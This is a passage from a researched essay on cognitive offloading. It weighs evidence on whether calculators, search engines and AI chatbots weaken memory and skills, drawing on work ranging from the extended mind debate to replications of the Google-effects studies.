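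The farmers' answers make sense for people who spend their days with saws and logs, and don't show that they couldn't think abstractly. Someone who says that tools need wood has evidently understood the word "tools". The farmers had learned to group things by what people do with them, while others had learned at school to group things by what they are. Intelligence tests give credit for the school answer, which may account for some of the rise in scores during the twentieth century.

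Luria's interviews don't show what caused the difference. The villagers who had been to school could also read, and many were younger or worked on the new collective farms. To find out whether reading itself changes how people think, researchers needed people who could read but hadn't been to school.

The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied literacy among the Vai of Liberia, who have their own script. Vai people usually learned it from a friend or relative and used it for letters and records, while others learned to read English at school. Levinson reports that knowing the script did not by itself transform people's memory, classification or reasoning. Literacy had far-reaching effects when it came with Western schooling. Scribner and Cole did find some narrower benefits of the script. For example, people who wrote letters in it were better at explaining a game to someone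 who couldn't see it, as you might expect, since a letter has to make sense to a reader who can't ask questions.

The Vai results support the idea that people get better at the particular things they practise. They give less support to the idea that a new tool changes how people think by itself. The script was a powerful tool, but people used it for letters and accounts and otherwise thought much as before. The broader changes came with schools, where teachers set exercises for years and made sure that pupils did them. If calculators or AI are like the Vai script, people may need something like a school to turn the time they save into a new way of thinking.

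### What the view has to predict

So far, there is no evidence that people use the effort a tool saves them on other tasks. Cecutti and Lee write that offloading frees mental capacity for other tasks, but Cecutti told Nautilus that he and his colleagues were speculating. Researchers have begun to measure how people use the effort that AI saves them.

The new skill may also be worth less than the old one. A driver who relies on satnav may get very good at matching arrows to junctions, but that skill is of no use when the battery dies. A bookkeeper with a calculator may do better. In an essay on AI and education, Jackson argues that estimation was always a separate ability from computation and that calculators never took it over, so their users still had something useful to practise. Language models, by contrast, can write and summarise for people, often better than a child who is still learning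 to write. If people form their ideas partly by writing them down, it isn't obvious what they would practise instead.

There is also a risk that the view becomes true by definition, because people are always learning something. A violinist who gives up the violin and watches television every evening forms thousands of new associations. Most people would say that she can no longer play the violin, even if one could also say that her skills have shifted to a new domain. If any new association counts as compensation, no experiment could show that a tool had made someone less able.

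To avoid this, people who hold the view need to say in advance what will improve. If a firm ran the office trial with calculators instead of AI, proponents might predict that bookkeepers given calculators would improve more at analysing accounts than those who kept working by hand, and that those who put most of their freed time into analysis would improve most. Cash and colleagues report considerable evidence that people who can offload information while they learn are less likely to retrieve it later. Proponents also need to say what those people learned instead and how well they remember it.

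The claim that capacity survives needs a separate test. If it is right, the bookkeepers who use calculators should learn an unfamiliar skill, such as a new language, as quickly as colleagues without calculators, and should recover their arithmetic once they practise again. They could do both and still be no better at analysing accounts. Cecutti, Chemero and Lee would then be right that the tool had done no lasting harm to basic abilities, but the bookkeepers would have lost a skill and gained nothing in its place.

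## The case for judging people together with their tools

Suppose the bookkeeper never has to work without a calculator. Testing her arithmetic with pencil and paper is a bit like testing a carpenter without a saw. The test measures a skill she doesn't need at work, so a low score needn't mean that she has become worse at her job. Some people who think unaided performance is the wrong measure claim that a tool can literally be part of its user's mind. Others say only that it is more useful to study the person and the tool together, or a whole team with its equipment.

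### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued for the stronger claim with a story about two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, always carries a notebook and writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the address and walks there too. Most of us would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked there instead, even with exactly the same brain.

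The argument rests on the parity principle, under which a process that would count as thinking inside the head should also count as thinking outside it. Clark and Chalmers illustrate this with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a player takes about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape mentally, but only about 300 to choose and press a button that rotates it on the screen. Players often press the button just to see whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. They think the implant's rotations would clearly be part of her thinking, and that the button's rotations should not be excluded merely because they happen outside her skull.

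Clark and Chalmers don't think every tool qualifies as part of a person's mind. In their example, Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, he can find the information easily, and he automatically trusts what he reads. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past, although they were less sure that this last condition was necessary. In 1998 they expected the internet to fail several of these conditions for most people. A phone on which someone looks up her own notes all day comes much closer to meeting them.

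An AI chatbot only partly meets these conditions. Its user may have it with her all the time, but she hasn't accepted its answers in advance, and it would be unwise to trust them automatically. She treats it like a knowledgeable stranger if she checks every answer, and more like Otto's notebook if she doesn't, in which case she comes to believe its mistakes. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* similarly describes chatbots as oracles that people consult rather than as extensions of themselves.

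In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark (2025) argues that it is human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" that include non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how we see both the threats and the promises of AI. Transformer quotes him as writing that the brain "is unconcerned about where and how things get done", and applies the idea to maps. If directions are always available and rarely wrong, you will arrive whether they come from your brain or your phone. Thamus could have accepted all of this, since he also thought that people would stop remembering what they could look up. He differed from Clark mainly in thinking that this was bad.

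### Why a tool is not an amplifier

In 1971 the psychologists Michael Cole and Jerome Bruner described mathematics as a "cultural amplifier", something a culture supplies that increases its users' powers of thought. Cole later decided the word was misleading. Cole and Griffin (1980) point out in *Cultural Amplifiers Reconsidered* that an amplifier makes a signal stronger without changing its structure. A 60-hertz hum comes out as a louder 60-hertz hum, and any other change means the amplifier is faulty. A tool for thinking, however, usually changes the structure of the task.

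Their simplest example is reproducing a long list of words. A twelve-year-old with a pencil will reproduce more of the list than a university student without one, but the pencil hasn't strengthened her memory. It lets her write and read the words instead of memorising and recalling them, which produces a better result.

An experiment that Ward and Jenkins published in 1965 suggests how much such a change can matter. Participants judged whether seeding clouds caused rain. Of the participants who heard about one occasion at a time, such as one when the clouds were seeded and it stayed dry, fewer than one in five reached the right conclusion. Those who saw the same information in a two-by-two table almost always got it right.

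Suppose, with invented numbers, that it rained on 30 of 50 days with cloud seeding and on 30 of 50 days without. A table of these results makes it obvious that seeding had no effect, because the reader only has to compare two fractions. Someone who hears about the hundred days one at a time is more likely to forget the days when nothing happened, and to be left with the impression that a lot of seeding was followed by a lot of rain. Cole and Griffin conclude that there is no need to suppose that literacy has changed how people reason in general. People need the table in front of them to get the benefit.

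Children and university students who hear that the canary is in the cage and that the cage is on the table often believe later that they also heard "The canary is on the table". In Liberia, Cole's group found that literate and illiterate adults were about equally prone to this kind of mistake. Years of reading and writing apparently had not changed this part of unaided memory.

Cole and Griffin use hunting to criticise the way psychologists usually test the effects of tools. Hunters with rifles will kill more deer than equally good trackers with bows, but nobody would conclude that the riflemen are deadlier with their bare hands, or test the idea by taking everyone's weapons away. Cole and Griffin complain that psychologists do something similar when they study how writing affects thought by giving people tasks to do without writing.

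Unaided tests can still be useful. Even Cole and Griffin acknowledge that a bow hunter may learn to creep closer to a deer, a skill that a rifle hunter needs less. One could check this by comparing how close each hunter can get unarmed.

### How a ship finds its position

On a large navy ship in the open sea, one person usually navigates. Near a harbour, one person can't do all the calculations, so a team takes over. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) described how such teams worked on American ships in the 1980s, and treated the whole team as the thinker.

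About every three minutes, observers on the two sides of the ship look through telescopic sights at landmarks on the shore and read each one's direction as a three-digit number. A recorder writes the numbers down and repeats them to a plotter, who draws a line on the chart for each landmark. The ship is where the lines cross. Two lines would be enough to locate it, but the plotter uses three, which in practice form a small triangle. If the triangle is large, someone has probably made a mistake.

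No one on the team works out the ship's position alone. The observers often don't think of their numbers as directions, and the plotter relies on other people's readings and on a chart that others surveyed. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, found that team members made surprisingly many mistakes, but that they caught and corrected nearly all of them before a wrong position left the team. Testing the sailors one by one would therefore give a poor idea of how safely the ship was navigating. On some ships an experienced navigator only watches the others work. If he helped, the team might make fewer mistakes, but it would probably also catch fewer.

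The team's reliability still depends on what its members can do. Sailors begin with the simplest jobs, such as reading the sights, and later move on to plotting. Because the plotter has done the observer's job himself, he can often guess what went wrong when he receives a bad number. If a machine read the landmarks, the team might make fewer mistakes but have more trouble explaining the ones that remained, because the next generation of plotters would never have used the sights.

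Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, describes distributed cognition as a perspective on thinking that involves several people and objects. He says this perspective makes no empirical claims of its own, so it isn't a discovery about where the mind ends. A researcher can choose to study a brain, a person with a notebook, a ship's crew or even a queue at an airport, where people's positions show the order in which they arrived, so nobody has to remember it. This is a sensible way to study ships, but a team's success doesn't refute someone who says that sailors have become worse at navigating, because that person has chosen to study the individual sailors.

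### Inherited ways of thinking

The unit of study can also be a whole society. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, argue that humans are cleverer than other animals mainly because they learn from each other over many generations, not because individual brains are so powerful. Their clearest example is counting. Many societies traditionally counted "one, two, three, many", while others used parts of the body to count to 10, 12, 17 or 28. A ten-year-old who has learned decimals and fractions can solve problems that would have seemed impossible to the cleverest adults in those societies. She doesn't need a better brain than theirs to do this, because she has inherited the results of thousands of years of work, including a symbol for zero that European elites at first resisted.

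Henrich and Muthukrishna think that intelligence tests largely measure skills of this kind. Over the last century, scores in the wealthiest societies rose dramatically, especially on abstract problems. They cite an analysis of many studies which found that education raises scores more reliably than anything else researchers have tried. They define becoming smarter as getting better at meeting the challenges of one's own society. They note that children in small-scale societies who go to school often become worse at finding their way through forests. By their standard, this may be no great loss to a child who will grow up to work in an office, and perhaps an adult who can't navigate without a phone has lost little either.

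Counting is an odd example to use in defence of calculators, however, because it is more like Krakauer's abacus. Someone who has learned decimals can use them without a device. Henrich and Muthukrishna make a strong case that individual ability depends heavily on culture, but that doesn't mean individual ability no longer matters.

The other half of their argument is about knowledge that no single person could hold. Human brains probably stopped growing about 200,000 years ago, while the stock of useful knowledge kept increasing, so communities divided it among specialists. How able a person seems therefore depends partly on who else is around. After the United States restricted immigration from Southern and Eastern Europe in 1924, patenting fell by two thirds across 36 fields to which Eastern Europeans had contributed, and native-born Americans' patenting fell by 62 per cent. These Americans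 had fewer colleagues whose ideas they could combine with their own, and are unlikely to have become less intelligent.

Dividing knowledge also makes it harder for people to judge what they personally know. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite experiments in the United States and China in which adults failed to distinguish what they understood from what someone else in their group understood. Someone who makes this mistake may not notice how much she depends on other members until they leave.

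### Reading mammograms with AI

Judging people together with their tools is easiest to defend when someone else relies on the result. A woman who goes for breast screening wants the clinic to find any cancer she has, and it hardly matters to her how well the radiologist would do alone.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results of a randomised trial with about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for the usual pair of radiologists without AI, and did not raise more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

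The trial gives better evidence about detection than about health. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Combined with the detection rates, this figure implies that for every 100 cancers in the group without AI, radiologists found about 74 at screening and 26 appeared later. In an AI group of the same size, they would have found about 95 at screening, and about 23 would have appeared later. Radiologists using AI therefore found about 21 more cancers, but only about three fewer appeared before the next screening. Finding the other 18 or so early may save lives, though some of them might never have done any harm.

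This is the right kind of experiment for comparing two ways to run a clinic, but it doesn't measure how well the radiologists who worked with AI would now do without it.

### Is the notebook part of Otto's mind?

The best-known objection to the extended mind comes from the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, in a chapter of Menary's (2010) collection *The Extended Mind*. They argue that Clark and Chalmers wrongly infer that Otto's notebook is part of his mind from the fact that it is coupled to his mind. The chapter opens with a joke about a pencil that thinks two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. A mathematician may need a pencil to finish a proof, but the pencil isn't doing any mathematics. Adams and Aizawa also hold that thoughts have meaning in themselves, whereas marks on paper mean something only because people interpret them.

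Clark replied in the same collection that a single brain cell doesn't think either. He judges a part by whether it does the right job in the larger system. This is a good answer to the joke, but it depends heavily on whether a notebook does the same job as a memory. Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, argues that it doesn't, because human memory reconstructs the past and helps to regulate what a person believes. For example, if Inga and Otto both heard that the museum had moved, Inga might never think of 53rd Street again without also remembering the news, but Otto's notebook would still list 53rd Street until he crossed it out.

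Some defenders of the extended mind accept such differences. They think tools can become part of a thinking system by complementing the brain, as pencil and paper do in long multiplication. *From computers to cultivation* contrasts this position with the parity principle. Otto's notebook is useful to him because it doesn't forget or reconstruct anything. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes the rival "embedded" view, on which people may depend heavily on tools, but the tools remain outside their minds.

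This dispute matters less than one might expect to the question of whether tools make people less able. Both sides think that Otto will find the museum with his notebook and get lost without it, so testing him wouldn't settle who is right. If he lost the notebook, they would disagree about whether he had lost part of his mind, as Clark and Chalmers would say, or just a notebook, as their critics would.

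### When the tool is gone

Clark and Chalmers considered the objection that a person's real abilities are those of the "Naked Mind", the package she can take anywhere, and conceded that there is "something to" it. But they replied that brains are unreliable too. Inga can't use her memory when she is asleep or very drunk, and nobody says her beliefs have disappeared. They think it is enough that a tool is generally there when its user needs it.

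The comparison is fair for one person with one notebook, but it is less reassuring when many people rely on the same service. If a bookkeeper comes to work drunk, her colleagues can do her sums, but if the whole office uses one AI system and it fails, they all lose the same ability at once. According to New Scientist, Clark is concerned that people who extend their minds into generative AI and other online services become vulnerable to events such as power cuts.

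Hutchins saw a team cope with a failure of this kind when their ship's gyrocompass, which gave the observers their directions, stopped working as they approached harbour. The team now had to start from a magnetic compass and add several corrections to get each direction. They had no plan for dividing up the extra work, but each man adjusted to what his neighbours passed him, and after a while they settled into an arrangement that worked. Hutchins (1991) argues in *Organizing Work by Adaptation* that the team as a whole found this arrangement before any of its members did. But the men could do this only because they still knew how to add the corrections and plot the lines, which a crew that had only ever read its position off a screen would not have known how to do.

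A tool can also belong to someone else. Otto owns his notebook and wrote every entry himself, whereas the company behind a chatbot can change its answers overnight, raise the price or close it down. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe information that someone had slipped into his notebook, and left the question open. They suggested that interfering with a person's surroundings might sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If so, withdrawing a service from people who can no longer think well without it is closer to injuring them than to inconveniencing them. People who accept the extended mind theory therefore still have reason to worry about dependence, because a person stands to lose more to a tool's owner as the tool becomes more fully part of her mind.

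## What memory keeps when information is stored elsewhere

People relied on one another to remember things long before they had files. In many couples, one person remembers the birthdays, the other remembers when the car needs a service, and each knows what to ask the other. In 1985 the psychologist Daniel Wegner called this transactive memory, a shared system in which each member remembers some things and also who knows the rest.

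Such a system works better if its members don't all learn the same things. The psychologist Andrea Hollingshead found that couples memorised more words than pairs of strangers did when each pair earned a reward for the number of different words they recalled. Each partner apparently skipped the words the other was likely to know. Someone who tested only one partner might conclude that she had a poor memory for some kinds of words, when she had sensibly left those words to him.

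A notebook can't take part in this way because it never prompts anyone or answers a question. A search engine comes closer. If people treat it as a partner, they can be expected to put less effort into remembering what it holds and more into remembering where to find it.

### The four experiments of 2011

In 2011 the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments on this idea. Other researchers had cited the experiments almost 1,300 times by October 2020, according to *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a Google Stroop* (Hesselmann, 2020).

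The colour-naming experiment tested whether people think of computers when they don't know an answer. Participants answered a block of easy or hard trivia questions. They then saw words in red or blue and pressed a key to show the colour, while keeping a six-digit number in mind. People take longer to name the colour of a word that is already on their minds, because its meaning distracts them. After hard questions, participants took an average of 712 milliseconds to respond to computer words, such as "modem", and 591 to respond to unrelated words. After easy questions the gap was much smaller, with averages of 603 and 559 milliseconds.

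In the recall experiment, 60 people read and typed 40 trivia statements, for example that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Half believed that the computer would save what they typed, and half that it would erase it. The people who expected erasure later wrote down about 30 per cent of the statements from memory, compared with about 20 per cent for those who expected a saved copy. Sparrow and her colleagues had also told half of each group to try to remember the statements, which made no significant difference.

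In the recognition experiment, 28 people took an easier test. After each statement, they learned that the computer had erased their entry, saved it, or saved it in a named folder. They later saw the statements again, half of them slightly altered, and judged whether each was exactly what they had read. They judged 93 per cent of the erased statements correctly, compared with 88 per cent of those saved without a named folder and 85 per cent of those saved in one. The loss from saving was therefore five to eight percentage points in recognition, compared with about a third in free recall. People picked the correct folder for only 23 per cent of the statements that had one.

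The folder experiment is the main source for the popular claim that we now remember where to find things instead of the things themselves. All 32 participants expected the computer to save each statement in a folder with a dull name such as "Facts" or "Data". They recalled 23 per cent of the statements but 49 per cent of the folders. However, the comparison favours the folders. Participants had to recall the statements without any hint, but were prompted for each folder with a question such as where the statement about the ostrich was. There were also only a few folder names to learn. Sparrow and her colleagues acknowledged both problems.

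They also concluded that people remember where to find something mainly when they have forgotten the thing itself. I don't think their figures support this. If anything, participants were more likely to remember a statement's folder when they also remembered the statement. On average, they recalled both in 17 per cent of cases, only the statement in 11 per cent, only the folder in 30 per cent, and neither in 38 per cent. Participants therefore knew the folder for about 61 per cent of the statements they remembered, but only about 44 per cent of those they had forgotten.

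### Which result failed to replicate

FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 2011 study, with the outcome "failed". Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) made that attempt as part of a project that repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, but they repeated only the study's colour-naming experiment. They found no significant effect in their first 104 participants, or in all 234 after they had recruited more.

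Sparrow objected that Camerer's team had shown each word several times, had asked for the six-digit number only at the end of a block, and had used computer words that were current in 2006, when she ran the original. Hesselmann tried again with methods closer to hers. He used up-to-date German words that other people had rated as strongly related to the internet, showed each word once, and gave participants a new number to remember before every word. The predicted pattern didn't appear in the 89 people he analysed, who took 821 milliseconds for internet words after hard questions and 825 for the others. The data were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. He had departed from his registered plan by leaving out people over 44, to match the original students more closely. Even so, the two replications together make it doubtful that hard questions bring Google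 to mind in the way Sparrow and her colleagues thought.

Neither replication tested whether people remember less of what a computer has saved, but it is easy to assume they did, and recent papers have made this mistake. For example, *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) mentions poorer memory for stored material and overconfidence after using search engines, then cites both replications as evidence that such findings don't always hold.

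The psychologists Schooler and Storm tested the saving effect in two experiments published in 2021, and found it only among people who had first practised with a saving process that worked. When the practice showed that saving was unreliable, participants remembered saved and deleted statements about equally well. The researchers found the effect again in the second experiment, which used a reliable computer and statements on ten different topics. People evidently adjust to how far they can trust the store.

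In their meta-analysis, *Google effects on memory*, Gong and Yang (2024) pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants, and describe the average effect as moderate. That average doesn't tell us how much less people remember of what they save, because it combines measures of very different things, including mental load, confidence in one's own memory and brain activity. One of the studies was about training older people's memory by smartphone. Gong and Yang also conclude that North Americans are more susceptible than others, but they defined positive numbers as stronger effects, and the coefficient they base this on is negative.

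### Less effort at the time of learning

People probably remember saved information less well because they put less effort into learning it. Kelly and Risko tested this explanation, the study-effort hypothesis, in 2022. Someone who has to recall a list from memory will repeat the words to herself or look for connections between them, which is tiring. If she expects to have the list in front of her, she has little reason to do this. On this account, the theory of disuse isn't needed to explain the forgetting, because the memory was weak from the start.

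Psychologists had long known of a similar effect, called directed forgetting. In these experiments, people see words one at a time, each followed by an instruction to remember or forget it, and are later tested on all of them. They do worse on the words they were told to forget, probably because they stop trying to memorize a word once they see that instruction. A message that the computer has saved a file may have much the same effect.

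In *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025) studied what people lose from memory when they rely on stored information. In each of two experiments, 40 students typed lists of words into a document. They could look at the document during the tests on the first two lists, and they got nearly every word right, so they had reason to trust it. The third list had 48 words in random order, six from each of eight categories, such as fruit. The researchers warned half the students that they wouldn't have the document for this test. The others found out only when the test began.

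Everyone saw and typed the same words for the same length of time, but the unwarned students recalled far fewer, by more than two standard deviations in both experiments. If scores followed a bell curve, the average unwarned student did worse than about 99 per cent of the warned ones. On a recognition test, unwarned students identified 68 per cent of the words they had seen, against about 85 per cent for the others, and mistook about twice as many new words for ones they had seen.

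They also lost some of the links between words, recalling words from fewer categories and being less likely to recall words from the same category together. Someone who loses her shopping list may forget the yoghurt, and that she needed anything from the dairy shelf. Earlier experiments by Lu, Kelly and Risko had suggested that people keep this outline even when they forget the details, but those lists had only 10 to 15 words on a single, obvious theme. Magen and Tomer-Offen think that weaker and more complicated connections also take some effort to remember. They tested categories of words, not places, but if they are right, people may also be worse at remembering which folder or device holds what than Sparrow and her colleagues hoped.

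### Faster work and poorer memory

In these experiments the researchers decided what people could offload, but outside the laboratory people choose for themselves, often many times an hour. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, studied this choice with a copying task in three experiments of 172 students each. The students viewed a pattern of everyday objects in one window on a tablet and rebuilt it in another, with only one window visible at a time. They could memorise several objects before switching or look back at the original repeatedly.

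In the first experiment, half the students had to wait two seconds whenever they wanted to look back. The others could look immediately, and did so more often, 3.6 times per pattern compared with 2.3. They also finished each pattern faster, in 49 seconds compared with 55, excluding the waiting time. But on a surprise test at the end, they put only 5.9 of the 12 objects in the right places, compared with 7.1 for those who had to wait.

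Students can remember more of what they look up if they know they will need it later. In the third experiment, the researchers made some students copy one object at a time, so they hardly had to remember anything. Of 12 objects, those who didn't expect a test later placed 1.8 correctly, while those who did placed 4.2, close to the 4.7 and 5.2 for students who could copy as they liked. So looking things up constantly doesn't prevent people from learning them.

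It does seem to take longer, though. The students who copied one object at a time took 35 seconds per pattern when they expected no test and 45 when they expected one. Students who could copy freely and knew about the test took almost exactly 45 seconds too. Grinschgl and colleagues suggest that the warned students used the mental resources that copying had freed. I suspect they also spent longer looking, and so gave up the speed that makes offloading attractive. In ordinary life people get no such warning, and they rarely know which of the things they look up they will later need to remember.

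### Reminders that fail to appear

People also offload things they intend to do. Setting a reminder may not make someone forget a plan, since unfinished plans tend to come back to mind on their own. She might treat the reminder as a backup and remember the plan as well, or she might rely on it entirely and stop keeping the plan in memory.

Dupre and Ball (2026), in *Let it go*, tried to find out which of these people do. They had 320 students decide whether strings of letters were words. The students also learned a few pairs of words, such as DUNE and MANOR. Whenever the first word of a pair appeared, much later, they had to press the space bar and type the second. Two groups had reminders on the screen during the later part of the first session, when these words appeared. Before the second session, the researchers told one of these groups that the reminders would certainly appear again,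 and the other that there was a 50 per cent chance. A third group never had reminders.

While they waited, students in the second session occasionally had to say what they were thinking about. Those without reminders were thinking about the word pairs roughly 40 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for those with a 50 per cent chance of a reminder and 15 per cent for those who felt sure of getting one. The last group thought more about the task in front of them but did not daydream noticeably more. In the first session, before students had any experience of the reminders, the groups had not clearly differed. People apparently keep a plan in mind until they have learned that they can rely on something else to store it.

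When the promised reminders appeared, students responded correctly to about 76 per cent of the words, compared with 24 per cent for those who never had any. When the reminders failed to appear, students who had been certain of them managed only 15 per cent, those who had expected a 50 per cent chance managed 21, and those who had never had reminders managed 29. So people who rely on a reminder may do worse without it than if nobody had offered one. But there were only four words to respond to, and Dupre and Ball call the evidence for this equivocal. The data were less than three times as likely if the difference was real as if it wasn't. The evidence that a working reminder helps is much stronger.

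### Learning the next thing

People might learn something new better if they stop trying to remember what they have saved. In *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, an early write-up of experiments published in 2015, Stone and Storm gave 20 students pairs of ten-word lists. Students studied the first list for 20 seconds, then either saved the file or closed it without saving. They then studied the second list, counted backwards for 20 seconds, and took a test on that list. They recalled 43 per cent of the second list when they had saved the first and 33 per cent when they hadn't, a difference of about one word.

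The benefit depended on whether students could trust the saved file to open. In a second experiment with 48 students, half got an error message whenever they tried to reopen a saved list. These students recalled 35 per cent of the second list whether or not they had saved the first. The other half, whose files opened, again recalled more after saving, 39 per cent compared with 30. The benefit also depended on the length of the saved list. In a third experiment, saving an eight-word list raised recall of the next list from 30 to 44 per cent, but saving a two-word list made no difference.

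These were small experiments, but other researchers have found the effect too. Runge, Frings and Tempel (2020), in *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory*, replicated it across three experiments and extended it to learned movements. *Saving-enhanced performance* (2019) reports that saving also helps people with other demanding tasks they do straight afterwards. Fellers and Storm (2024), in *The saving enhanced memory effect can be observed when only a subset*, found a benefit even when people saved only some items. In a press release, *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, the Association for Psychological Science quotes Storm's explanation that people can "re-allocate cognitive resources" from the saved information to the new.

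Saving a list of words can leave a student remembering fewer words overall but with access to more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student who saves nothing remembers four words from the first list and three from the second. If she saves the first list, she remembers two words from it and four from the second, a total of six instead of seven. But as long as the file opens, she also has all ten words of the first list, which gives her access to fourteen words.

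Nobody has directly measured whether saving information leaves people remembering more or less overall. Stone and Storm didn't analyse recall of the first list, and students who had saved it got to study it again before the test anyway, so the gain and loss can only be compared across experiments. Saving a list raised recall of the next one by about 30 per cent in relative terms, and in Sparrow's recall experiment, expecting a saved copy lowered recall of the saved statements by about the same proportion. These figures are weak evidence of an even trade because the materials and tests were quite different, and recall fell a good deal more among the students in Jerusalem who trusted their documents. My guess is that people usually remember somewhat less but can look up far more.

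This would be awkward to check properly. A researcher would have to let people save the first list and then test them on it without the file. After one such surprise, they would no longer trust the file, and both the loss and the gain might disappear. Each participant could therefore provide only one useful trial, so the study would need a great many participants. It should also retest the second list after a week, because these experiments tested it within a minute, and remembering a word for a minute hardly makes up for losing a fact one would have kept for years.

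### Searching for an answer and being given one

The participants in all these experiments had at least read the information they stored. Someone who looks up a fact may never have known it, and what she learns depends on how she finds it. In 2008 Carr blamed search engines for shallow reading, but researchers now compare them with chatbots and treat search as the more demanding option.

*Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) describes seven experiments by Melumad and Jin Ho Yun. The 10,462 participants learned about a topic from either web search or a chatbot, then wrote advice on it for a friend. Those who used the chatbot developed shallower knowledge. The researchers judged depth from participants' own reports, human ratings and software that extracts information from text, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning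 feel easy*. In some experiments, both groups received the same facts, so the difference wasn't merely due to the chatbot providing less information.

According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 people who did not know where the advice came from also found it less helpful, informative and trustworthy when it followed chatbot use, and were less willing to take it. The researchers suggest that a summary spares people the work of finding sources and putting them together themselves, according to the abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). This is close to the study-effort hypothesis, except that people skip the work of understanding as well as memorising.

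However, participants wrote the advice soon after their research, and thin advice doesn't prove that they knew little. People who put little effort into a topic may also put little effort into writing about it. A later test of what people know would be more convincing, and Barcaui ran one.

Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, randomly assigned 120 undergraduates who were learning about AI to study with or without ChatGPT. Forty-five days later, they all took a surprise test. The ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the other group 6.85, according to ScienceAlert's *Study Finds ChatGPT May Help You Learn Faster But There's a Catch*. This is some of the more useful evidence on the subject because the assignment was random and the students had time to forget what they had studied.

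Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive crutch” that weakens memory, new research suggests*, notes that tools like ChatGPT can speed up initial learning. If the ChatGPT group finished sooner, they may have remembered less partly because they studied for less time. Their score was 16 per cent lower, so if they saved much more than 16 per cent of the time, they may even have learned more per hour, though this assumes, unrealistically, that they would have scored nothing without studying. A student who wants to know the material two months later is still worse off unless she spends the saved time studying. To separate the effect of using ChatGPT from the effect of studying for less time, a trial would have to ensure that both groups studied for the same number of hours.

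Other studies of students and chatbots have mixed results. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT users reported less mental load than search engine users but engaged with their research in less depth. In another experiment it describes, students who used ChatGPT felt more engaged but did worse on a test than those who studied in the usual way. By contrast, *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pools 12 randomised trials of personalised learning aids based on language models, with 955 participants. Students who had the aids scored about half a standard deviation higher on tests of knowledge.

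The reviewers rate the certainty of that average as very low, and the trials' results vary so much that a new trial could plausibly find anything from a large harm to a very large benefit. A chatbot can help some students remember and make others forget, because a program that keeps asking a student questions makes her recall things, while one that answers her questions may remove the need to. The same difference matters in experiments on problem solving, which test whether students learn a method as well as facts.

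### Memory capacity

All of this concerns memory for particular things, such as a list of words or the content of a course. The students who trusted their documents remembered little of the third list, while their classmates, who differed only in having been warned a few minutes earlier, remembered much more. The warning can't have improved anyone's ability to remember, so the warned students must have done better because they had a reason to memorise the list.

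Grinschgl and colleagues tested working memory after the copying task. In their first experiment, students who could look back freely scored about the same as those who had to wait, on tests of both visual patterns and sequences of locations. In the later two experiments, students who didn't know about the memory test scored about a fifth of a location lower on the sequences. The evidence for this difference was weak, and scores weren't clearly related to how much students had offloaded. The sessions lasted about an hour, which is too short to expect copying pictures to shrink working memory.

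Florean and colleagues call concerns about long-term effects "mainly speculative" at present. A person could save everything for ten years and end up knowing much less than she otherwise would, even though her memory worked as well as ever. A test of memory itself would have to use new material, as with the drivers in an unfamiliar town, and participants would need to know beforehand that they would have no copy. If heavy savers then remembered less than other people even when trying, that would suggest reduced capacity, or at least lost habits of memorising. If they remembered as much, they would be missing only the information they had never tried to learn.

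## Learning a skill while a tool does the work

Riva and colleagues note that some researchers call the failure to acquire a skill "never-skilling". A pupil who never learns to divide fractions will also struggle with algebra, because algebra lessons require that skill, whereas a pupil who never learns the date of a battle can look it up whenever she needs it. Never-skilling is harder to notice than skill decay because the pupil has no earlier performance to look back on, while a bookkeeper who has slowed down can remember being faster. Researchers have to compare the pupil with others who learned without the tool.

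### Calculators in the classroom

Researchers who study how people learn a skill while a tool does the work have most often studied calculators. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside traditional lessons generally became better at pencil-and-paper arithmetic and problem solving than pupils who had the lessons alone. The exception was Grade 4 (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to set average pupils back in basic skills.

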